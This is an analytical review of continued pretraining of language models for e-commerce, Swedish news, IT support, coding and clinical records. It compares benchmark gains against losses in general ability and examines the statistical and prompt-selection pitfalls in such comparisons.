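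### The cost to general ability

e-Llama scored almost the same as its base model on an established set of English language-understanding tests, 71.6 against 71.8 at 8B and 76.3 against 76.6 at 70B. A company that checked only those tests would have missed the larger drops on a harder English leaderboard, which includes reasoning puzzles and graduate-level science questions. The 8B model fell from 17.2 to 12.6 on that leaderboard, and the 70B model fell from 29.7 to 28.7.

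Llama 8B lost about a quarter of its score on the harder tests, although half of its training text was replay. The larger model may have had more capacity for new material, but it also trained at half the smaller model's learning rate, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of learning rate.

eBay can undo some of the loss by averaging the parameters of the adapted and original models. As the researchers moved the average towards the original 8B model, the general score rose and the e-commerce score fell, both almost in a straight line. This lets a company choose its compromise without more training, although it has to give up some of the new ability to recover the old.

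### News text alone made the Swedish model worse

Bonnier News had 21.7 million articles in its archive. Borggren and colleagues removed near-duplicates, press releases, obituaries and automatically generated reports on matches, house sales and the weather. This left 14.6 million articles, or 8.5 billion tokens.

They then built a benchmark of six tasks, called BonEval, from the company's own material. In three tasks, the model writes a headline, an opening paragraph or a bullet-point summary for an article. In two others, it assigns an article to one of 19 topics or lists the people, places and organisations central to it. The sixth consists of 11,960 general-knowledge quiz questions. The summary task has only 100 test items, while the other four article tasks have 8,192 each.

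The first experiments used Mistral's 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 model, in the version without instruction tuning. The researchers trained it once on news alone and once on each of seven mixtures of news and replay data (code, English text, general Swedish text or a combination of these). Each type of replay data made up 10% of any mixture that included it. Each run used about 8.4 billion tokens, so the runs with replay contained less news.

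| Ministral 3 3B | Unchanged | News alone | News with all three kinds of replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 18.6 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| Opening paragraphs | 26.2 | 25.4 | 26.8 |
| Summaries | 42.3 | 39.4 | 42.2 |
| Topics | 70.4 | 52.5 | 70.4 |
| Central names | 29.8 | 23.7 | 29.3 |
| Quiz | 51.1 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Average | 39.73 | 36.98 | 41.48 |

Training on news alone improved the quiz score by 9 points but made the model much worse at sorting news articles by topic. A company that tested the model only on factual questions would have missed the drop. Replay restored the topic score and kept nearly all of the quiz gain. About four fifths of the full mixture's improvement over the original model came from the quiz, and most of the rest came from headlines.

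Borggren and colleagues used the full mixture from then on because it had the highest BonEval average. Selecting a recipe this way can fit a model to its test. They used separate validation articles during development, which guards against fitting particular articles but not against favouring these six tasks. The full mixture may also have won by luck, since it was only 0.14 points ahead of the one without English. The mixture with English and Swedish but no code scored a point lower than the mixtures with just one of those languages, which is strange unless single runs vary by about that much.

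Such luck is less of a concern for the final model. The researchers chose the recipe at 3B and then trained a new model at 8B, so a lucky 3B run could not raise the 8B score.

### Gains on Bonnier's tests, losses on public ones

The researchers adapted the 8B model with full training, which updates every parameter, and separately with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains small additional matrices, which limits how much training can change the model. Both adapted models improved on BonEval, but their average scores fell on the Swedish part of EuroEval, a public benchmark.

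| Ministral 3 8B | Unchanged | Full training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonEval average | 41.59 | 44.14 | 44.47 |
| EuroEval average | 58.73 | 45.86 | 57.39 |
| Sentiment | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Names in text | 66.4 | 50.6 | 66.9 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 51.7 | 39.6 | 59.9 |
| News summaries | 35.3 | 31.9 | 35.0 |
| Reading comprehension (written by a language model) | 75.7 | 70.5 | 69.3 |
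| General knowledge (machine-translated) | 58.1 | 30.6 | 53.3 |
| Common sense (machine-translated) | 43.7 | 17.7 | 36.8 |

The public tests may fail to detect the gain. Three of the seven are translations or were generated by a language model, and such tests can contain awkward Swedish or reward knowledge of other cultures. The LoRA results fit this explanation fairly well. The LoRA model lost 5 to 7 points on each of those three tests. On the four tests from original Swedish text, it gained 8 points on grammar and changed by at most half a point on the others.

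The other reading is that the training produced a narrow gain and weakened general ability. The evidence for this is strong for the fully trained model. It answered 48% of the translated general knowledge questions correctly, while the unchanged model answered 68% of the same questions correctly, so poor translation cannot explain the drop. It also lost 16 points on names and 12 on grammar, where translation is not an issue.

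The news summary results also count against the first interpretation. Neither adapted model improved on the task, even though it closely resembles one of Bonnier's own and some of the articles are in the training corpus, which should have favoured the adapted models.

Choosing the mixture on BonEval did not cause the losses on public benchmarks. At 3B, all eight mixtures lowered the EuroEval average by more than 7 points, and the best of them scored only 0.2 points higher than the chosen one.

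### Facts about Sweden and headlines from a rival

The best evidence of transfer comes from SwedishFacts, a test of factual knowledge about Sweden that co-author Jenny Kunz had published separately. The unchanged 8B model scored 20.62, on a scale where 0 matches random guessing and 100 is perfect. Full training raised the score to 40.82 and LoRA raised it to 42.24.

This result hardly depends on the choice of mixture, unlike the BonEval average. At 3B, all eight mixtures scored between 30.1 and 33.7, up from 15.8 for the original model. Training on news alone gave a score of 31.3, so most of the gain did not come from the replay text. The model was trained on articles rather than practice questions, and could apply what it learned to an outside test.

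It is unclear whether the result depended on this archive. General Swedish text also contains many facts about Sweden, and the researchers did not train a model on the same amount of such text without the news. The result also concerns facts that newspapers are likely to mention, so it is weak evidence about tasks that require something other than knowledge.

Writing skills carried over less reliably. Borggren and colleagues tested the models on search-engine headlines from Svenska Dagbladet and summaries from Aftonbladet, two newspapers that belong to Bonnier's competitor Schibsted. The headline score rose from 20.1 to 21.8 with full training and to 23.9 with LoRA. The summary score rose 1.7 points with LoRA but fell 2.1 with full training. For the 3B model, all eight mixtures made the Aftonbladet summaries worse.

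For a newsroom, the more useful comparison is with the instruction-tuned version of Ministral, which anyone can download. It scored 29.3 on Bonnier's headlines, far above the two adapted models' 21 to 22. The researchers restored much of this headline-writing ability to the LoRA model without further training by subtracting the original model's parameters from those of the instruction-tuned version and adding the difference to the LoRA model's parameters.

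| 8B models that follow instructions | Ministral 3 Instruct, unchanged | LoRA model with instruction tuning added |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 29.3 | 29.8 |
| Opening paragraphs | 32.0 | 35.0 |
| Summaries | 46.3 | 49.9 |
| Topics | 71.9 | 70.5 |
| Central names | 23.2 | 24.0 |
| Quiz | 57.8 | 67.0 |
| BonEval average | 43.4 | 46.0 |

Training on Bonnier's archive therefore barely improved headlines once both models could follow instructions. The gains on opening paragraphs and summaries are larger than the reported 95% intervals, although these do not cover variation between training runs. The largest gain was again on the quiz. The same addition lowered the fully trained model's average from 44.1 to 38.6, perhaps because full training had moved its parameters too far from those of the model that Mistral had instruction-tuned.

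### Hitachi's test of recall, reasoning and writing

Many business questions require more than a single fact. In *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026) tested whether continued pretraining on a product's manuals enables a model to answer difficult support questions about that product. The product is JP1, Hitachi's software for managing companies' IT systems.

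The team continued pretraining the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-72B on 18.3 million tokens of JP1 manuals, release notes and other documents, plus about nine times as much general Japanese text by file size. They then fine-tuned it on 12,305 questions and answers that GPT-4 wrote from the manuals. Hitachi publishes JP1 manuals on its website, so the base model may already have been trained on some of them.

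The test consisted of ten real customer questions that service desk staff had found too difficult and passed on to experts. The paper gives an invented example in which a customer asks how many jobs finished normally the previous day. A certain command prints a performance report, and certain items in the report count finished jobs. The model has to conclude from these facts that the customer should run the command and check those items, then explain this clearly.

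To find out where a model fails, the team asked each question in three ways:

1. The prompt contains only the question. The model has to recall the facts, draw the conclusion and write the answer.
2. The prompt also contains the relevant passages from the manuals. The model still has to reason and write.
3. The prompt contains the correct conclusions. The model only has to write the answer.

If a model does better in the second version than in the first, it was failing to recall facts. If it does better in the third than in the second, that suggests it was failing to reason. If it still scores below 100% in the third, it has trouble composing a complete answer even when it has the content it needs.

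Each model answered every question ten times. The unadapted Qwen model then checked the answers against lists of required points, which the team had drawn up with a JP1 expert. In a preliminary check of 100 answers, its verdict differed from the expert's on three.

After three passes through the manuals, the adapted model succeeded 39% of the time when given only the question, matching the unchanged model with the relevant passages in its prompt. Tsunokake and colleagues conclude that continued pretraining had solved the recall problem. The adapted model did much better when the prompt contained the conclusions, but still fell well short of 100%, so training on the manuals had not fixed its reasoning or writing. GPT-4o succeeded more than 90% of the time when given the conclusions.

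A company could read the same result as a case for retrieval, because the unchanged model did just as well when given the right passages. A perfect search system would supply those passages, but real ones are less reliable, so training may still have an advantage in practice.

All of these percentages are rough because they come from only ten questions. If a model tended to get all ten attempts at a question right or all ten wrong, the 39% would have a standard error of about 15 points, and the equal scores could hide a large difference. The unchanged model also lacked the fine-tuning on 12,305 questions, so the comparison does not isolate continued pretraining. With the fine-tuning held constant, models trained for more passes through the manuals had better recall and a higher success rate, which is some evidence that the manuals mattered.

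Hitachi's results match eBay's on perplexity and Bonnier's on replay. When the team left out the general Japanese text, the model became slightly better at predicting the relevant passages from the manuals, but it succeeded less often when given the correct conclusions. This suggests it had forgotten some of its ability to write answers. Cutting the fine-tuning from three passes to one had a similar effect.

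### What the experts thought of the answers

JP1 experts also rated one answer from each system to twenty support questions, including the original ten.

| Number of answers out of 20 | Not useful | Useful, but contains misinformation | Very useful, needs some changes | Ready to send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unchanged | 13 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen with retrieval | 13 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
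| Qwen, adapted | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The adapted model gave ten useful answers and the unchanged model gave seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nine of the adapted model's ten contained misinformation, so an expert would have to check them before a customer saw them.

The model may also have benefited from how it was chosen, because the team sent the experts the version with the highest success rate on the original ten questions. Six of its answers to those questions were useful, compared with four of its answers to the other ten. When the prompt contained the correct conclusions, nine of its answers to the original ten were useful and three were ready to send. The experts' ratings therefore support the finding that the model's reasoning limited the quality of its answers, but they are weak evidence that continued pretraining made it better at support work.

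### Cursor's test before reinforcement learning

eBay and Bonnier did not fine-tune their adapted models for particular tasks, so their results do not show whether an early lead survives later training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a partial test of this. Cursor makes a code editor, and Composer 2 is its model for carrying out programming tasks. The company started from the open model Kimi K2.5 and continued its pretraining on a mixture consisting mostly of code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely.

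| Accuracy (%) in Cursor's set-up | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, from the company's own coding sessions | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench, public | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, public | 65.1 | 73.7 |

These gains combine the effects of both stages, and reinforcement learning could account for most of them. Their size also depends on the evaluation set-up. Kimi's developers report 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual, and Composer 2 would lead that score by less than one point.

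A separate experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, comes closer to isolating the effect of continued pretraining. Cursor trained three versions with small, medium and large amounts of it, then gave all three the same brief fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss on code earned higher rewards after a fixed number of steps. In Cursor's announcement, *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes better base knowledge as "reliably translating into a better agent".

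Three versions of one model are weak evidence for "reliably". If the amount of continued pretraining made no difference, the three rewards would still fall in the expected order one time in six. The experiment also had no version without continued pretraining, so it cannot show how much the smallest amount helped. The rewards come from reinforcement learning, so they measure how well the model learned its training tasks, not how well it performs on unseen ones. Cursor does not say how much of the code was private.

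Cursor's finding that lower loss goes with better results need not contradict eBay's. Cursor varied only the amount of training, while eBay varied the learning rate, which also affects how much a model forgets.

When Cursor compared base models, it ignored benchmarks of multi-step programming tasks because it had found that reinforcement learning can drastically change how well a model performs them. If fine-tuning has a similar effect on how models handle product listings or news articles, the leads that eBay and Bonnier measured could grow, shrink or disappear once the companies train their models for specific jobs.

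## Hospital records tested on new tasks, later years and other hospitals

Researchers can use hospital records to check whether a model's early lead survives fine-tuning. They don't need a judging model or reference summaries, because the records show whether a patient died, how long the patient stayed and whether the insurer paid. Every note has a date, so researchers can train on one period and test on a later one. They can also test a model from one institution on another's patients. The labels have gaps, though. For example, a patient who goes back to a different hospital may count as not readmitted.

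### NYUTron and the effect of a later test date

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, trained a model, NYUTron, from scratch on 7.25 million notes from NYU Langone, a group of New York hospitals. It has 109 million parameters and, like RoBERTa, learned by filling in masked words. The team then fine-tuned it to predict from a discharge note whether the patient would return to hospital within 30 days.

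The model's AUROC (multiplied by 100, so guessing gives 50) was 84.1 on randomly held-out notes from the training period, 80.2 on notes from the following months, and 78.7 when the hospitals ran it on new notes in early 2022. The random split therefore overstated performance in use by 5.4 points.

With about 390,000 labelled notes for fine-tuning, NYUTron scored 2.4 to 3.2 points higher than similar models trained only on general or biomedical text. It also scored 2.1 to 3.7 points higher in $F_1$ on a public task that involved marking treatments, events and departments in notes from a Boston hospital. Both the task and the hospital were new, although every model was first fine-tuned on labelled Boston notes.

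Pretraining on notes from outside NYU also worked. *A large language model for electronic health records* introduced GatorTron, a model pretrained on over 82 billion words of clinical text, including notes from the University of Florida's hospitals. After fine-tuning on all of NYU's labels, GatorTron predicted readmission at NYU as well as NYUTron did (80.1 against 79.9). NYUTron did better when both had only 1,000 labels, but results varied widely between runs.

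Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned NYUTron to predict readmission from admission notes, then tested it on new patients from later months at each of the group's four hospitals.

| Labelled notes from the hospital | AUROC, fine-tuned on all four hospitals | AUROC, fine-tuned on that hospital alone |
|---|---|---|
| 102,275 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| 51,545 | 73.0 | 73.2 |
| 4,502 | 69.9 | 71.6 |
| 3,451 | 51.2 | 57.2 |

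At the smallest hospital, the model did no better than guessing, even though its pretraining text included notes from there. If that hospital supplied the same share of the test notes as of the training notes, its test set had roughly 440 notes and 60 readmissions. The standard error would then be about 4 points, so the six-point gain from local fine-tuning could be chance. But the model scored 70.9 at this hospital on notes from the training period, and chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 20 points.

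The model predicted the words of the later notes about equally well at all four hospitals, with perplexity between 2.97 and 3.07, so perplexity did not reveal the problem.

### Lang1 and prediction without labelled examples

Lang1 is NYU Langone's larger successor to NYUTron. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Training drew equally on 80 billion tokens of hospital notes and 627 billion tokens of web text. The 1B version trained on 314.5 billion tokens in total, enough to cover the notes about twice and about a quarter of the web text once. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are from the paper's revised version (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

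The team trained Lang1 from scratch. It has no base model, so its results bear on continued pretraining only indirectly.

The test suite, ReMedE, has five tasks: predicting readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay, the patient's burden of chronic illness, and whether the insurer will refuse the claim. For most tasks, the labelled training notes run from 2013 to May 2021. One test set comes from the same period, a second from the rest of 2021 and a third from 2024.

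The last of these is the most useful. Lang1 was pretrained on notes up to 2023, so it may have trained on later notes that record what happened to patients in the 2021 test. None of the pretraining notes are from 2024. Some of the 2024 patients had been in hospital before, but removing them raised the scores slightly, by 0.4 to 0.7 points on three tasks. Returning patients were older on average, which may make their outcomes harder to predict.

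The researchers tested Lang1 repeatedly during pretraining, without any fine-tuning. Its accuracy on science questions and questions about biomedical abstracts rose as training went on. On the hospital tasks, its AUROC stayed near 50 or below throughout. Fine-tuning it to follow general instructions did not help.

One likely reason is that a doctor writes a discharge note before anyone knows whether the patient will return, so predicting the next word of the note gives the model little practice at predicting the return. Some of the contrast may also come from the format of the questions. The hospital tasks ask for a lettered option, while the sample questions from the two comprehension tests show no letters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that lettered options alone can change how models compare.

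Without fine-tuning, larger general models did better on at least one task. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 94.2 at predicting death in hospital but only 60.4 to 71.1 on the other four tasks. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because published case reports describe the signs of approaching death. Web text contains much less about why insurers refuse claims.

### Lang1 after fine-tuning

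| Mean AUROC on the five tasks, 2024 notes | |
|---|---|
| Lang1 1B, fine-tuned | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, fine-tuned with LoRA | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 671B, not fine-tuned | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 59.5 |

The 2025 version of the paper reported that Lang1 beat the fine-tuned general models by 3.64 to 6.75 points, depending on the task. The average gap to the 70B model in the table (4.7 points) falls within that range, but the gap to the small Llama (12.8 points) is well above it.

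The team fine-tuned the 70B model with LoRA to save memory, a lighter method than the full fine-tuning it used for Lang1 and Llama 3.2 1B. Llama 3.2 1B is also closer to Lang1 in size, but the two differ in tokeniser, general training text and amount of training (9 trillion tokens for Llama), so Llama 3.2 1B's low score can't be attributed to a lack of hospital notes alone.

The gap to Llama is also suspiciously wide. A version of Lang1 with no pretraining, fine-tuned on every available label, scored only 4.7 points below the pretrained version on readmission. In the NYUTron study, models without clinical pretraining were at most 3.2 points behind on that task. General pretraining is unlikely to be worse than none, so the fine-tuning settings may have suited Llama badly. The Lang1 researchers searched for a good learning rate for each model, but with only five short trials.

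Lang1's lead was largest when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled notes, it scored 17.9 points higher than a Llama 3.2 1B model given continued pretraining on biomedical text, and it stayed ahead at every larger number of notes. This suggests that published medical text is a poor substitute for hospital notes, although here too the models differ in more than their pretraining text.

A direct test would continue the pretraining of Llama 3.2 1B on NYU's notes and compare it with the original after fine-tuning both in the same way. The closest result Jiang and colleagues report is that continued pretraining from an open model is cheaper than starting from scratch but stops improving earlier, and that how much the general starting point helps depends on the task. Training Lang1 1B from scratch cost about $180,000 at cloud prices.

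### Transfer between the five tasks

To test transfer, the team fine-tuned a separate copy of Lang1 on each of the five tasks and scored every copy on all five. They also fine-tuned one copy on all the tasks together.

Fine-tuning on readmission raised the scores on the other four tasks. Learning to predict death helped the model predict length of stay, but the reverse did not hold. This may be because, in the hospital's data, patients who died had often stayed either a very short or a long time, so a high risk of death helps to predict length of stay. But patients with long stays died at about the same rate as those who left on the day they arrived, so knowing that a stay was long does little to predict death.

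This is better evidence of transfer to new tasks than most company reports contain, because the outcomes differ and the test notes are from a later period. But all five tasks use notes from the same hospitals and require the model to choose a lettered option, and several depend on how ill the patient is. A model that started near chance could improve on all of them by learning to answer with a letter or to recognise a very sick patient.

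This transfer did not require clinical pretraining, since fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on readmission also improved its scores on the other four tasks. Lang1 scored higher than Llama on the tasks it had not been fine-tuned for, probably because it learned more from the same examples. Less damage from fine-tuning is an unlikely explanation, since neither model had much ability on these tasks to lose.

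The difference is clearer when a single model is fine-tuned on all five tasks. Compared with separate models for each task, Lang1 lost an average of 0.4 points, while Llama lost 10.4 and the biomedical version of Llama lost 3.4. Poor fine-tuning settings could have contributed to Llama's loss here too.

### Lang1 on patients in Boston

MIMIC-III is a public collection of records from intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. The researchers fine-tuned Lang1 and Llama 3.2 1B on labelled notes from either NYU or MIMIC-III, then tested all four resulting models on MIMIC-III.

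Lang1 did almost as well when fine-tuned on New York labels (NYU) as on Boston ones (MIMIC-III). Its readmission score was only 1.2 points higher with the Boston labels, and Jiang and colleagues report a difference of 0.4 to 1.8 points across readmission, death and length of stay. Llama did better with the New York labels, by 2.5 points on readmission. NYU had 8.6 times as many labelled notes for that task as MIMIC-III, and Llama's advantage disappeared when the team cut the NYU notes to the same number.

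Lang1 beat Llama by 0.6 to 9.6 points when both were fine-tuned on the same data. Pretraining on New York notes may therefore help in Boston, though the same doubts about Llama as a comparison apply. The results for death and length of stay are also imprecise because those tests had only about 570 notes each, and about 60 of the patients died.

### A Stanford model with further training in Toronto and Boston

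Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, tested continued pretraining directly. Their base model, from Stanford, has 141 million parameters and was trained on the records of 2.57 million patients there. Each patient's record is a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests, rather than text, and the model learns to predict the next code as a language model predicts the next token.

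The researchers continued this training separately on records from SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and on MIMIC-IV, which covers adults in intensive or emergency care at the Boston hospital. They also trained a new model from scratch at each site. They tested all the models on eight prediction tasks: death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission, and five abnormal laboratory results, such as very low blood sugar. For each task, they froze the model and trained only a simple classifier on its output. None of the test patients were in the local pretraining data.

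The table gives the mean AUROC on the eight tasks, by the share of local records used for pretraining.

| Share of local records | SickKids, Stanford model | SickKids, from scratch | MIMIC-IV, Stanford model | MIMIC-IV, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | – | 82.8 | – |
| 1% | 87.6 | 83.7 | 83.0 | 81.5 |
| 10% | 88.7 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| 40% | 89.8 | 89.1 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| All | 90.1 | 90.0 | 84.8 | 85.0 |

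Continued pretraining on all the local records added about two points at each site. Scores rose on all eight tasks at SickKids and on every task at MIMIC-IV except readmission, for which the whole dataset had only 259 readmitted patients. Training the model built at SickKids further on MIMIC-IV produced a larger gain of 3.9 points, and training the model built at MIMIC-IV further on SickKids records added 3.5. The base and adapted models differ only in the further training, so this is much cleaner evidence than Lang1's lead over Llama.

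Guo and colleagues conclude that continued pretraining needs 60 to 90% less local data than training from scratch. They base this on the smallest share of local records at which the adapted model was no longer significantly worse than a local model trained on all of them, which was 10% at SickKids and 40% at MIMIC-IV. But with 10% of the SickKids records, the adapted model was still 1.2 points behind the local one, with an interval from 3.0 behind to 0.4 ahead. It gained only a third as much from 10% of the records as from all of them. With 40% it achieved most of the full gain, so the saving at SickKids is probably nearer 60% than 90%.

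As with Lang1, the benefit was greater when labels were scarce. With 128 labelled patients per task, continued pretraining added 3.0 points at SickKids and 4.0 on MIMIC-IV. With the same 128 patients, the adapted models came within a point of conventional decision-tree models trained on every available label. The team also used much larger validation sets to choose settings, so a hospital with only 128 labels might do worse.

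### From coded records to text

Predicting the next code is closer to the test tasks than predicting the next word of a note, because the codes after the moment of prediction may include another admission or treatment for an abnormal result. The Stanford model's pretraining therefore resembled the test tasks, which may be why the model improved on them while Lang1 stayed near chance until fine-tuning.

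Unlike a language model, a classifier on a frozen model cannot lose marks for a badly formatted answer. It also cannot write or follow requests, so further training cannot damage those abilities. The study can show that continued pretraining improved predictions about patients, but not whether it causes the kind of forgetting that eBay and Bonnier found.

A model trained on coded records can lose information when it is applied to another hospital's data. The Stanford model can process only the 65,536 codes in its vocabulary, and the team dropped the rest. It processed 51% fewer events than the local model on SickKids data and 31% fewer on MIMIC-IV, but after continued pretraining it matched the local model on both. A language model would not lose information this way, because it can split an unfamiliar word into known tokens.

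The study also split patients at random rather than by date, so its scores may overstate performance in later years, as NYUTron's did. It involved three institutions, but the team tested each adapted model only at the hospital that had supplied the extra records. They did not test the model adapted at SickKids on MIMIC-IV, which would have shown whether training on one hospital's records helps with another hospital's patients.

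## Medical models compared with the models they were built from

Developers trained many medical language models on public text, such as research articles, rather than on hospital records. They usually started from an open model, so anyone can download and compare both versions. Jeong and colleagues compared ten medical models with their base models. Before fine-tuning, most of the medical models did no better overall, and some did much worse.

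### The models and the tests

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) tests seven pairs of text models, each a medical model and the model it was built from, on exam-style questions. The extended 2025 study tests ten pairs, adds questions about clinical notes, and compares the models after fine-tuning. The medical models have 7 to 70 billion parameters and were built from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B.

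The medical models trained on quite different data. BioMistral, BioMedGPT-LM and two sizes of Meditron trained on research articles, and Meditron also trained on clinical guidelines, so these four are ordinary examples of continued pretraining. The three Med42 models trained largely on medical questions, instructions and flashcards. Clinical-Camel trained on chatbot conversations, 20,000 articles and 4,000 exam questions. The training data for the two OpenBioLLM models is undisclosed.

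The paper counts 22 text datasets, although its list contains 21. Thirteen test medical knowledge, mostly with exam questions. The other eight contain questions about real clinical notes, such as whether a patient has diabetes or what an acronym means. The researchers did not test medical models on knowledge datasets they had already trained on, which excluded Med42 from all thirteen and Clinical-Camel from two.

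### A separate prompt for each model

Small changes in a prompt can affect two models very differently, so Jeong and colleagues searched for a good prompt for each model. They used a default format and ten randomly drawn formats, which varied in headings, punctuation and spacing. Combining these with ten sets of three worked examples gave up to 110 prompts per model and dataset, and they kept the one with the highest accuracy on validation questions. If a medical model's developers recommended a format, the researchers used it and varied only the examples. In the zero-shot tests, only the format could vary.

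For each pair and dataset, they then drew 10,000 bootstrap resamples of the test questions. The medical model wins if the 95% interval for its lead over the base model is entirely above zero, loses if the interval is entirely below zero, and ties otherwise.

Despite the number of prompts tried, the search was weaker on nine of the thirteen knowledge datasets because each had only 11 to 33 validation questions. With 11 questions there are only twelve possible scores, so many prompts probably tied for best. The choice of prompt was therefore partly luck, but this doesn't obviously favour either model in a pair.

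### Few wins before fine-tuning, small ones after

| | Comparisons | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, zero-shot | 89 | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 89 | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, zero-shot | 75 | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning | 26 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
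| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning | 75 | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

Many of the losses came from answers in the wrong format. When constrained decoding limited the models' answers to option letters, zero-shot losses on knowledge questions fell from 31 to 13 and wins rose from 8 to 15. BioMedGPT-LM had 11 of the 31 losses. On some clinical notes it refused to answer or produced irrelevant text, perhaps partly because its developers gave few details of how to prompt it. But it probably had not lost medical knowledge, because after fine-tuning it beat its base model on three of the four knowledge datasets.

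Some of the wins are also doubtful. Clinical-Camel and the first version of Med42 account for 13 of the 21 zero-shot wins on clinical notes. Both were trained on conversations, while their base model, Llama 2 70B, was not instruction-tuned, so Jeong and colleagues warn that these gains may be overestimates. The largest leads, of around 20 points or more, came on four datasets that ask whether a patient has a particular condition. The notes in those datasets are too long to fit three worked examples into the prompt, so the researchers could not check whether examples would reduce or eliminate these leads. After fine-tuning, both medical models tied with Llama 2 70B on all eight datasets.

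Because of the same length limit, the three-example test could include only three clinical-note datasets, two of which are about acronyms. The 56.7% loss rate therefore comes from 17 losses in 30 comparisons on a narrow set of tasks.

Medical training gave its best result when the models were fine-tuned. Every medical model at least matched its base model on the knowledge questions, but the average gain was only 1.6 points. A gain that small could count as a win in over half the comparisons because the researchers had dropped the smallest tests for fine-tuning. These were nine datasets with 100 to 310 test questions, dropped because they had only five training questions each. If two models disagree on a fifth of the questions, a lead has to exceed about 9 points to count as a win on a 100-question test, while 1.4 points is enough on the largest test, which has 4,183 questions.

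The ties before fine-tuning may therefore include real gains or losses of a few points. There is stronger evidence that the medical models lost more often than they won, at least when models write their own answers. With constrained decoding, they won and lost about equally often on the knowledge questions.

The four models trained on articles and guidelines are the most relevant to continued pretraining. After fine-tuning, they beat their base models in 11 of 16 comparisons on knowledge questions and none of 27 on clinical notes. Training on research articles apparently helped them slightly on exam questions but not in reading notes, which are full of abbreviations and unfinished sentences. However, the base models also did very well on the notes after fine-tuning, so there may have been little room to improve.

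The fine-tuned models' scores are all for trained tasks, since the researchers fine-tuned each model on a dataset's training questions and tested it on the same dataset. They did not test the fine-tuned models on other tasks. They used LoRA for the text models, and full fine-tuning might give different results.

### How the choice of prompt reversed the result

Clinical-Camel shows how much results depend on the prompt. For questions on clinical knowledge, the prompts selected by the search for Clinical-Camel and Llama 2 70B had identical instructions and almost the same layout. Clinical-Camel's prompt has the word "Question" between double asterisks, followed by an equals sign, while Llama's has three hash marks before the word and a colon after it. The worked examples could also differ.

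Jeong and colleagues compared Clinical-Camel with the model it was built from on 11 knowledge datasets. When both models were given the prompts chosen for Clinical-Camel, it did significantly better on six datasets and significantly worse on none. When each model was given its own prompts, Clinical-Camel did significantly better on none and significantly worse on four. Both comparisons used three worked examples and the same significance test.

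The researchers then repeated the comparison for all the models, using only prompts chosen for the medical model and counting any lead as a win. The zero-shot win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on knowledge questions and from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes. Part of the rise came from dropping the significance test, because without it every tie became a win or a loss. If the 50 ties on knowledge questions had split evenly, the win rate would have risen to about 37%. The choice of prompt would then account for the remaining 37 percentage points.

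A company can introduce this bias unintentionally. Larkfield's engineers might spend weeks refining prompts for their adapted model, then run the base model once with the final prompt. eBay avoided the problem by choosing the number of worked examples to suit its base model. The developers of medical models have often been less careful. The ten text models come from seven releases, and by Jeong and colleagues' count, only four releases included a comparison with the base model. Two partly allowed for the effect of the prompt, and none tested for statistical significance.

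Choosing the best prompt for each model requires labelled validation questions, which a company facing a truly new task doesn't have. An adapted model might also cope better with a careless prompt, and using only the best prompts would hide that advantage. Larkfield could report the average score across all prompts as well as the score with the best one.

### Tests the medical models had probably not seen

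In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) chose tests that were probably not in the medical models' training data. They used 347 recent multiple-choice cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 140 from *JAMA*, along with tasks such as summarising notes and assigning diagnosis codes.

| Accuracy (%) | *NEJM* cases | *JAMA* cases |
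|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 74.6 | 65.0 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 74.1 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 64.3 | 57.1 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 30.0 | 17.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 46.4 | 52.1 |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.2 | 27.9 |

Only the 70B pair compares a medical model with the model it was built from, and their scores are nearly equal. According to Jeong and colleagues, OpenBioLLM 8B was built from the version of Llama 3 8B without instruction tuning, and BioMistral was built from an earlier version of Mistral Instruct. The gaps for the smaller models therefore combine the effect of medical training with a difference in instruction tuning or model version. These gaps can still help a hospital choose which model to download, because the general models in the table were available to everyone.

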